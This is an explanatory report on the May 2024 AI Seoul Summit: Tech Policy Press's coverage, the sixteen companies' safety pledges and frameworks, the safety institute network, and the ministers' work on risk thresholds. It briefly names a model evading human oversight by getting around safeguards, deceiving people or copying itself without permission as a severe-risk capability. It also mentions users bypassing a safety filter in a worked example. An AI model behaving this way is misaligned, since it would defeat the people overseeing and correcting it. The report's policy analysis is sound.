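# Tech Policy Press on the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024

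## The Seoul summit and what Tech Policy Press published about it

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on the safety of advanced AI, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. It focused mainly on frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety pledges there, and a group of governments agreed to link the public bodies that test such models. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy, covered the summit in a monthly digest of digital policy. In the same weeks, it published a good deal more on AI legislation than on the summit.

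### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The UK convened the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit (also called the Bletchley summit), on 1 and 2 November 2023. Senior officials, technology executives, researchers and civil society groups took part. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, their purpose was to monitor frontier models, discuss their risks and benefits, and find areas where countries could work together.

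Twenty-eight countries signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, according to GZERO Media's *Bletchley leaders gather in Seoul*. The United States, China and the European Union were among the signatories. The governments accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or by accident, and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response, with each country free to choose its own approach. The declaration set no tests, thresholds or deadlines for companies or governments.

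The second meeting came so soon because participants at Bletchley worried about how fast the technology was advancing. CSIS reports that they wanted a summit every six months, with South Korea hosting in May 2024 and France in 2025. Only the Seoul summit kept to that schedule, as France held its AI Action Summit in February 2025, nine months after Seoul.

The agenda also widened, and the word "safety", which was in the first summit's name, was dropped from the second's. A note on the outcomes, published by the law firm Freshfields on 23 May, lists three priorities. On safety, governments were to reaffirm their Bletchley agreements and work out a roadmap. On innovation, they were to stress the value of promoting AI development, and on inclusivity, to champion fair sharing of its opportunities and benefits.

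### What came out of the summit

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* page lists the outcomes as separate announcements. Different groups backed each one, so it is easy to confuse who agreed to what.

| Output | Who stood behind it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI (published before the summit) | Independent experts; no signatories | A survey of the evidence on risks |
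| Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, plus the EU | A political statement on the three themes |
| Statement of Intent toward international cooperation on AI safety science | The same ten countries and the EU | The starting point of the international network of AI safety institutes |
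| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East | Voluntary pledges on managing severe risks |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | An agreement to work on thresholds for severe risk |

The Seoul Declaration is the broadest and least specific of these documents. The leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, and they supported cooperation between countries with different AI rules. In *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary for the Korea Economic Institute of America, Ramage points out that the declaration welcomed the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which was due for discussion that September. Ramage thought that the makings of a common intergovernmental framework "may be beginning to take shape". The declaration created no such framework, and the ten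 countries behind it were mostly wealthy allies of the United States.

Governments commissioned the interim scientific report at Bletchley, and a group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, wrote it. Its standing therefore differs from that of a negotiated diplomatic text. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it before the summit. Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2024) notes that the experts sorted the risks into three categories. The first is malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The second is malfunction, which includes unreliable products, biased decisions and the possibility that people lose control of a system. The third is systemic risk, which includes disruption of the labour market, the concentration of the industry in a few firms, and damage to privacy and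 the environment. The experts acknowledged in the report that they disagreed about how likely the gravest outcomes were.

The scientific report covered a wider range of risks than the pledges that followed it. It listed job losses and market concentration among the risks of general-purpose AI, while the companies and ministers focused on severe risks from frontier models. This difference is relevant to the criticism that Tech Policy Press had published after Bletchley.

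### Tech Policy Press

Justin Hendrix is the chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press. The biography with his podcast episode *AI* (2024) still described the outlet that May as "a new nonprofit media venture", concerned with the intersection of technology and democracy. Hendrix previously ran NYC Media Lab and spent more than a decade at *The Economist*.

Tech Policy Press publishes its own reporting, transcripts of US congressional hearings and a podcast, which was still coming out at least weekly in September 2026. Much of the rest comes from outside academics, advocates, consultants and lawyers. The outlet does not endorse these contributors' opinions, including those in some of its regular features. Freedman Consulting, a US firm, writes the monthly roundup of American tech policy, and the monthly global roundup is based on the work of Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks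 new rules in the G20 countries.

### One paragraph on Seoul

Tech Policy Press covered the Seoul summit in its *Global Digital Policy Roundup* for May (Giardini, Buza and Fritz, 2024), published on 12 June, three weeks after the summit. The roundup covers content moderation, AI, competition and data governance, country by country. Seoul has a three-sentence paragraph under international cooperation, between the Council of Europe's new convention on AI and an update to the OECD's principles. No other Tech Policy Press text on Seoul from those two months has been found, though articles with other subjects in their headlines may well discuss it.

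Giardini and colleagues report that 27 countries signed a document on severe AI risks, that China joined the discussions but did not sign it, and that a smaller group including the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent. Their list of the smaller group is complete and correct. The detail about China is the most informative in their paragraph, because China had signed at Bletchley.

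Giardini and colleagues call the ministers' text the "Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks", but its actual title is the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Their wording is close to a headline on the UK government page about a "new commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks", and may come from it. They also leave out the EU, which Freshfields counts alongside the 27 countries. Both errors are minor, but a reader who searched for the document under the name in the roundup would have trouble finding it.

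The larger omission is the pledges by sixteen companies, which were the summit's most concrete product and which the UK government had promoted as a "historic first". The roundup doesn't exclude voluntary promises as a rule, since it reports that eight more companies had joined Canada's voluntary code on generative AI. It also omits the interim scientific report, so someone who relied on this paragraph alone would think Seoul was a purely diplomatic event.

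The roundup is meant to summarise official developments and link them to government sources. It contains no assessment of whether the summit succeeded, whether the promises were strong enough or whether the right people attended, so citing it as Tech Policy Press's verdict on Seoul, favourable or unfavourable, would be a mistake.

### What else the outlet was running

The American counterpart, *May 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Tolentino, 2024), came out on 1 June and does not mention the summit. It leads with a 31-page AI policy roadmap from a bipartisan group of US senators, which recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development. Industry groups praised the roadmap, but civil society groups mostly did not. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, called it "too flimsy to protect our values", and thirteen organisations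 published their own "shadow report". Hendrix interviewed some of them for the podcast.

This roundup covers US policy and has good reason to put Congress first, but it doesn't tell readers that two of its items were directly connected to the Seoul summit. Lau and Tolentino report that the US AI Safety Institute had published its strategic vision, which aims to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices and support coordination around it. The US Commerce Department had released that document on 21 May, the first day of the summit, along with a plan for cooperation between institutes in different countries. Their industry section covers a $2 million fund that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up for AI education among voters, but not the pledges that both companies had just made in Seoul.

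*The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024), an opinion piece from 22 May, the summit's second day, comes closer in subject. It discusses the people who fear that AI could end humanity or worsen existing social harms. It is illustrated with a photograph of the British foreign secretary at Bletchley Park, but the text does not mention Seoul. Frazier, a law professor, argues that this community deserves to be heard because it spans many countries and professions and includes people who build AI and would lose money from strict rules. Frazier is much less sure that it has achieved anything, noting that an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development made headlines but changed nothing, and that OpenAI and Meta were, according to press reports, about to release models that could reason and plan. Frazier expected the next few months to show whether the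 community was a movement or a collection of vague concerns.

The summit under way that day provided evidence relevant to Frazier's question. OpenAI and Meta were among the companies that signed the pledges, which focus on the severe risks this community had been warning about. Whether the signatures count as evidence of the community's influence depends on what the companies did afterwards, which nobody could know in May 2024.

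Hendrix's own contribution that week was the 19 May podcast episode, in which he spoke with the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker about a new history of AI and how to report on technology. The episode's page has no reference to Seoul, though the two may have discussed it.

None of the May or June headlines in Tech Policy Press's site index contains the word "Seoul". On and around the two days of the summit, the outlet ran articles on the environmental provisions of the EU's AI Act, online safety rules in Britain, labour at American technology companies' operations in Africa, and the use of AI in India's election campaign. An article on Colorado's new AI law followed on 24 May. There were many binding or potentially binding measures that month, and Clifford Chance, like Tech Policy Press, put the EU's AI Act and the Senate roadmap ahead of the summit in its summary of May.

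### The comparison with Bletchley

No headline in the Tech Policy Press index from October or November 2023 contains "Bletchley". One mentions "summits" in general, in a playful list with orders and forums. The difference between one such headline around Bletchley and none around Seoul is too small to support any conclusion, including that Tech Policy Press covered Bletchley heavily and then lost interest.

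Going by headlines alone also misses relevant articles. The headline of Chen (2023), *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, published on 15 November 2023, doesn't mention a summit, but the article begins with a speech that the US vice president, Kamala Harris, gave to coincide with the Bletchley summit. Harris defined AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Chen, the policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, thought this was clever politics but a poor basis for policy.

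According to Chen, two camps had been competing over AI, one worried about human extinction and the other about present harms to workers, civil rights and the climate. Politicians could please both by calling everything "safety". But Chen argues that the word steers governments towards remedies such as standards, audits and reporting requirements, and away from what Chen considers the fundamental questions of how companies profit from surveillance and from the declining power of workers. Chen takes a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American criminal justice. The Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this framing made lawful state violence more legitimate, and that reformers ended up improving police procedure while the prisons grew.

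The analogy explains how such a narrowing could happen, but a single case from another field cannot establish that it was happening with AI. Chen also grants that AI should be safe and that many people were doing useful work to make it so. The disagreement is over whether technical safety rules displace deeper reforms or can exist beside them. Chen could not have had the Seoul summit in view, but it provides some evidence for each side. The interim scientific report counted labour disruption and market concentration as risks, so the safety agenda did not entirely omit them. But the specific promises that companies and ministers made concerned evaluations, thresholds and risk mitigation, which is close to the "routine of technical auditing, evaluation, and risk mitigation" that Chen had expected.

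Chen and Frazier both draw on research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who treat AI safety more as a community of people than as a concept. Chen describes that community as well funded, well connected and increasingly able to set the terms of debate. Frazier, writing six months later, says its early efforts had mostly failed.

Tech Policy Press's coverage of the two summits therefore differed most clearly in genre. Bletchley prompted a contributor to write a critique, while a digest covered Seoul in three sentences. By September 2024, headlines in the Tech Policy Press index were closer to the substance of the Seoul pledges. One was about measurement problems in safety frameworks, and another was about whether a US government initiative on AI safety was "just another voluntary commitment".

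## What the sixteen companies promised and what they did

Tech Policy Press left the company pledges out of its May 2024 digest. Almost two years later it ran *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, in which Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) describe an "accountability deficit" across the whole series of summits. They argue that nobody has a framework for tracking progress from one summit to the next, and that without monitoring, the commitments "risk becoming performative". They are mainly concerned with how little civil society influences the summits, and they do not examine the sixteen companies. The company pledges are still a good test of their argument, because the pledges came with a deadline and a document outsiders could check.

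### The text

The companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine were based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu AI (China). According to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts four additions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): 01.AI and Minimax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States.

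Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework sets out how a company will measure severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. The full text of the commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups eight numbered pledges under three outcomes.

| Outcome | Pledge | What the company undertakes to do |
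|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risks | I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| | III | Explain how it will choose and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model |
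| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| 2. Accountability | VI | Keep to pledges I to V, and assign staff and sufficient resources to them |
| 3. Transparency | VII | Publish how it is carrying out pledges I to VI, with exceptions |
| | VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its adherence to it |

A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. The company itself judges whether either exception applies. It should still share the details with "trusted actors" such as its home government, again "as appropriate". Pledge VIII is weaker still, since a company that consulted nobody could fulfil it by saying so.

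The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained why in public updates. Separately, they affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a fictional company, Orrin, is training a model called Orrin-2. Under pledge I, it assesses the risks and decides the most serious is help with biological weapons. Under pledge II, it needs a risk threshold, the level at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company reduces it. Orrin tests people without laboratory training on how to produce a dangerous pathogen. It decides the risk is intolerable if the success rate of people with access to the model is more than 20 percentage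 points higher than that of people with only a search engine.

The search-engine group succeeds 15% of the time and the Orrin-2 group 50%, a gain of 35 points, which puts the model over the threshold. Orrin applies the mitigations it described under pledge III. It trains the model to refuse such questions, adds a filter, and tightens security so that nobody can steal the weights and remove these protections. In a second test the Orrin-2 group succeeds 27% of the time, which reduces the gain to 12 points, so Orrin may release the model under pledge IV. If users had found a way around the filter and the gain had still been 30 points, Orrin would have had to find better mitigations or withhold the model.

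Orrin made every important decision here. It chose which risk to test, designed the test, judged whether the filter was good enough and picked the figure of 20 points. If it had picked 10, the same second test would have ruled out a release. The signatories agreed that thresholds should draw on views from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", and that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But nobody outside the company has to approve the threshold or confirm the result. Governments agreed at Seoul to work on their own thresholds, but the companies did not have to wait for them.

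A company can also change its thresholds after setting them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded on tests of cyber ability. The final framework, released that August, no longer contained them.

### The objection about enforcement

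Critics immediately objected that the pledges were voluntary and fell far short of what governing the technology would take, the Washington Times (2024) reported from Seoul on 22 May. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, argues more specifically that AI companies write the commitments, define the risks and choose the evaluation criteria, but don't have to justify their safety decisions in any forum. Competition makes this worse, because once one company weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks could allow this, because they measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released.

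Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* article cites an April 2024 Politico report on an earlier promise, made at Bletchley. Leading developers had agreed to let the UK's AI safety institute, the government body that tests advanced models, examine their models before release. According to Politico, three of the four developers had not done so.

The Seoul text did little to settle that dispute. Pledge I mentions evaluations by a company's "home government" and other bodies that government deems appropriate, but it contains no promise of access before release. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, and none of the sixteen was headquartered in Britain. The UK, which co-hosted the summit, therefore left without a clear claim to test any signatory's models.

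The UK government defended the pledges by pointing to the range of companies that had signed them and how much they had promised. Companies from the United States, China and the Middle East had agreed to the same outcomes, including a promise to hold back any model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. A voluntary text could bring such a group together at once, which no national legislature could have done. Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the interim scientific report, also welcomed the pledges, but told Tech Monitor that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

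Bengio therefore agreed with the critics that the pledges were not enough by themselves. They disagreed about whether the pledges were useful in the meantime, and the best evidence on that is the record of what the companies published.

### Who published a framework

As Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, three of the sixteen companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had frameworks before the pledge, and the other thirteen were promising something new. By September 2024 only one more company, Magic, had published a framework, and it was not one of the original signatories.

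The total then rose quickly. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the summit in France. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025, so the deadline probably had some effect. xAI released the first draft of its framework on 10 February, the day the summit opened.

Ten of the original sixteen had published frameworks, including seven of the thirteen that previously had none. Those seven were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Two later signatories, Magic and Nvidia, brought the total to twelve out of twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* list gives partial credit to IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and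 Zhipu AI had published no framework, and neither had the later signatories 01.AI and Minimax.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, still counts twelve companies with published frameworks in September 2026. The companies that missed the deadline have gone more than a year and a half without publishing, and the commitments provide no penalty for that. All of them had promised a framework by a fixed date, and the text has no exemption for companies that fall behind, though a company whose models lag could argue that it has nothing to report because the pledges cover only frontier models.

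The companies had also promised more than publication. In February 2025, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, checked whether the signatories had kept the rest of their commitments. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most had failed on at least one component, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something by then.

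Hickok and colleagues are right that the summits produced no official system for tracking commitments. But METR, the Midas Project and academic researchers have closely tracked the companies' Seoul pledge. They can establish which companies have kept it, but they have no power to act against those that haven't.

### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it fulfils to the highest standard. A phrase such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment. After the first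 round of scoring, two other researchers reviewed every score for consistency.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall was in things a competitor had already agreed to do.

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and no company had agreed to meet it, so these figures do not mean that a typical company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. They read only the frameworks, so a company with good practices would score badly if its document was vague, and strong promises would score well even if the company ignored them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The rankings depend a good deal on what an assessor counts. Meta scored 21% here,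 but AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave it 5%.

Some individual results bear directly on the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Pledge II had asked for thresholds that could be assessed, but many companies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most made no firm commitment to drastic steps such as pausing development, the subject of pledge IV. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, a common way for a company to check that it is following its own rules.

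Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks from the seven companies that had issued at least two, covering twelve revisions and 710 individual commitments. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI that would substantially speed up AI research compared with 2020–2024, such as by a factor of two. In the revised version, the baseline was simply "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

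Zhu then asked whether readers could have learned of each change from the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of material changes, they could not. The figure was 30% when Zhu gave credit to accounts that mentioned the general type of change. Companies were less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them, leaving 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings unidentified. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to explain changes publicly.

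The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added, and it gives a minor loosening the same weight as the loss of a central promise. Zhu used Claude models for the first pass and the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore more reliable than the exact share that went unannounced.

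### From pledge to law

Two sets of rules have since made parts of the pledge harder to ignore. One is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish frameworks on how they plan to mitigate catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers inside the companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Brookings describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce.

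The EU's AI Act instead places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that chose to sign | Large frontier developers | Companies that choose to sign, to show compliance with the AI Act |
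| Safety framework | Promise to publish it | Must publish it | Must give it to the AI Office |
| Changes to it | Public updates with reasons; no time limit | New version and justification within 30 days of a material change | Changelog; update to the AI Office within five business days |
| Sanction | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | None in the code itself; the AI Act behind it is binding |

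CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the Seoul text with later rules, including New York's RAISE Act, and finds the same four elements in nearly all of them: a safety framework, transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Whistleblower protection is common in the later rules but absent from the Seoul text. This similarity does not prove that legislators copied the Seoul text, since some companies had frameworks before the summit.

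It is too early to know how much enforcement will matter. Under SB 53 the state can fine a company for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine could also give companies a reason to promise less. The law also does not define a "material modification". Zhu counts 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision, which xAI published without describing any of them. SB 53 was already in force, but Zhu does not conclude that xAI broke the law. Across all companies, the share of changes that companies did not identify was no lower after the law took effect than before, but the comparison covers only eight revisions, too few to show much about the law's effect.

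Under SB 53, a company still writes the standard it must follow and largely decides for itself whether to hold back a model.

The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes delay a product on safety grounds, but it is not evidence that the Seoul pledge caused the delay or that a company with lower standards would have done the same.

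## The network of safety institutes and the governments' promise on risk thresholds

Tech Policy Press's two policy roundups for May 2024, both published in June, mentioned AI safety institutes only in passing. Giardini and colleagues named the Statement of Intent on AI safety science and its signatories but did not describe its contents, and Lau and Tolentino gave the US institute's new strategy a single bullet point. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), published on 25 October, gave a fuller account, summarising a comparison of the institutes by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest. Iyer considered the institutes "critical" to AI governance but noted that they had "very little regulatory authority".

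Two articles from 2026 return to this weakness. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the British institute "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But they warn that its access to those models is under threat because the institute has no legal power to demand it and relies on the companies' goodwill. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes about Germany, whose National Security Council decided only in June 2026 to create an institute. Four cities were competing to host it, but Wählisch thinks its location matters far less than its mandate and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk.

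### What an institute does

Britain and the United States set up the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), governments gave them three jobs: basic research, testing models with companies before release, and writing guidance. One public body rarely does all three. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, argued that each job helps with the others. For example, research on measuring dangerous capabilities leads to better tests, and the test results show what developers need guidance on.

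CSIS compares the institutes to the US road safety agency, the NHTSA, whose crash tests and star ratings carmakers use in their advertising. The comparison overstates the institutes' powers, since the NHTSA can also set binding vehicle standards and order recalls. The AI body closest to the NHTSA is the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Iyer reports that Araujo and colleagues left the office out of their "first wave" of institutes because of this enforcement role.

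Critics also worry that the institutes will become too close to the industry. The institutes need good relations with companies to get access to models, which could make them reluctant to publish unwelcome findings. CSIS points out that, unlike a company's own testers, the institutes have no financial stake in a model's success. That is an advantage, but they still have a reason to avoid offending companies that can deny them access.

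### The Statement of Intent

The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) on 21 May. They praised the creation of institutes and said they intended to make their testing methods compatible. They then listed steps that this "may include":

- strengthening one another's capacity for research and testing
- sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, "as appropriate"
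- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations and data sets, or creating them together
- setting up shared technical resources.

In the last paragraph they declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

The statement contains no budget, secretariat or timetable, and it gives the institutes no new powers. It doesn't require companies to hand over models. Institutes don't have to share test results with their partners, because the governments agreed to share such information only where they consider it appropriate.

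A looser text made it easier for more governments to sign. The United States and Britain had already agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would work closely together, but some other signatories had no institute. South Korea announced its own at the summit.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the summit, according to CSIS. Iyer also dates the launch to Seoul. The members date it to 21 November 2024, when their institutes and offices met in San Francisco and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement. The summit produced the political agreement and an American plan, and the network started work six months later.

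Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent, which made them potential members of the network. But in September, Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced a list of members that left them out and included Kenya, which had not signed. The network therefore began with the EU, represented by the European Commission, and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

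Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in Tech Policy Press that governments have set up similar organisations "in 10 other countries", and link to a UK government announcement of the Seoul agreement. The figure may come from that agreement, which had ten signatories besides Britain, counting the EU. But signing the agreement did not create an institute. Germany was one of the ten and is only now setting one up, as Wählisch reports.

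In San Francisco, the members chose research, testing, guidance and inclusion as their four priorities. They planned to share research results, build common testing practices, agree on how to interpret tests, and make tools available to countries at all levels of development. Each of the four carries the qualification "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

CSIS had recommended before the meeting that the network set specific deliverables and timelines, but the mission statement contains neither. CSIS's reason was that cooperation takes up the time of the few qualified staff, who also have to deal with the G7, the OECD and the United Nations.

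According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), delegates at the meeting conducted a "first-of-its-kind" joint evaluation of a model in several languages. The lessons were about method and were meant to make safety tests "more robust and reproducible" across languages and cultures. The delegates also pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes.

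Reproducibility is difficult. Suppose institutes in Kenya and South Korea each put the same 100 dangerous requests to a model, one in Swahili and the other in Korean, and the model refuses 70 in Swahili and 90 in Korean. The model may be less safe in Swahili. But the gap could also arise because only the Kenyan testers counted partial answers as failures, or because one team let the model write longer answers. Unless the institutes agree on such details beforehand, they cannot tell whether the gap comes from the language or from how they ran the tests.

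### Three new names

Within thirteen months of the San Francisco meeting, the British institute, the American institute and the network had all dropped "safety" from their names.

| Body | Original name | New name | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| US institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 |
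| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* adds that the institute gained a team on criminal misuse and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute's remit therefore narrowed, but it still covered the severe risks that governments had discussed at Seoul.

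The American change is harder to interpret. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that left the institute with largely the same responsibilities, including international work. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word "safety". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but still write guidance and evaluate systems for safety and vulnerabilities.

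Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, sees the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness, but MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents it as a continuation of the institute's "core mission". MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied Congress to establish the institute in law and so had an interest in its survival. Both descriptions can be true, since the centre kept its testing work while the administration gave it different priorities.

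The network also changed after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a "re-focus" on the science of measurement and evaluation. Britain became the network's coordinator. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke mainly of trust as a basis for adopting AI and gaining its benefits, while the founders had put more emphasis on reducing harm.

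The members met again in July 2026, this time in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference. They had just completed their first best practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It addresses the problem in the Swahili and Korean example by advising evaluators to define each test's purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable, and record what they did. It also advises them on elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a weak result doesn't merely reflect a badly run test.

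Individual institutes published related work. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. Canada's wrote about how much evaluators should disclose, since some details could help people misuse a model. France's advised evaluators with limited resources to first ask what decision a test could change. The network planned to work next on AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. Its ten members, including the United States, were the same as in November 2024.

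### What the ministers promised

The second agreement between governments came on 22 May 2024, the day after the leaders' statement. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU said they planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be "severe" without appropriate mitigations. They wanted to work with companies, civil society and academics, and had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The group was much broader than the ten countries behind the Statement of Intent, and included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

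The governments named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. The first was meaningfully helping non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The second was a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The governments did not list cyberattacks, although many companies set thresholds for them.

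Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said in the government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set the threshold at which risks become severe. In principle, a government standard could have shown whether a company's threshold was too lenient.

That press release goes further than the agreement, though, describing the countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers planned to "identify thresholds" and hoped to have proposals ready for consideration, but they did not promise to adopt any or apply them to companies. They also recognised their role in "promoting credible external evaluations" of dangerous models, but did not require them.

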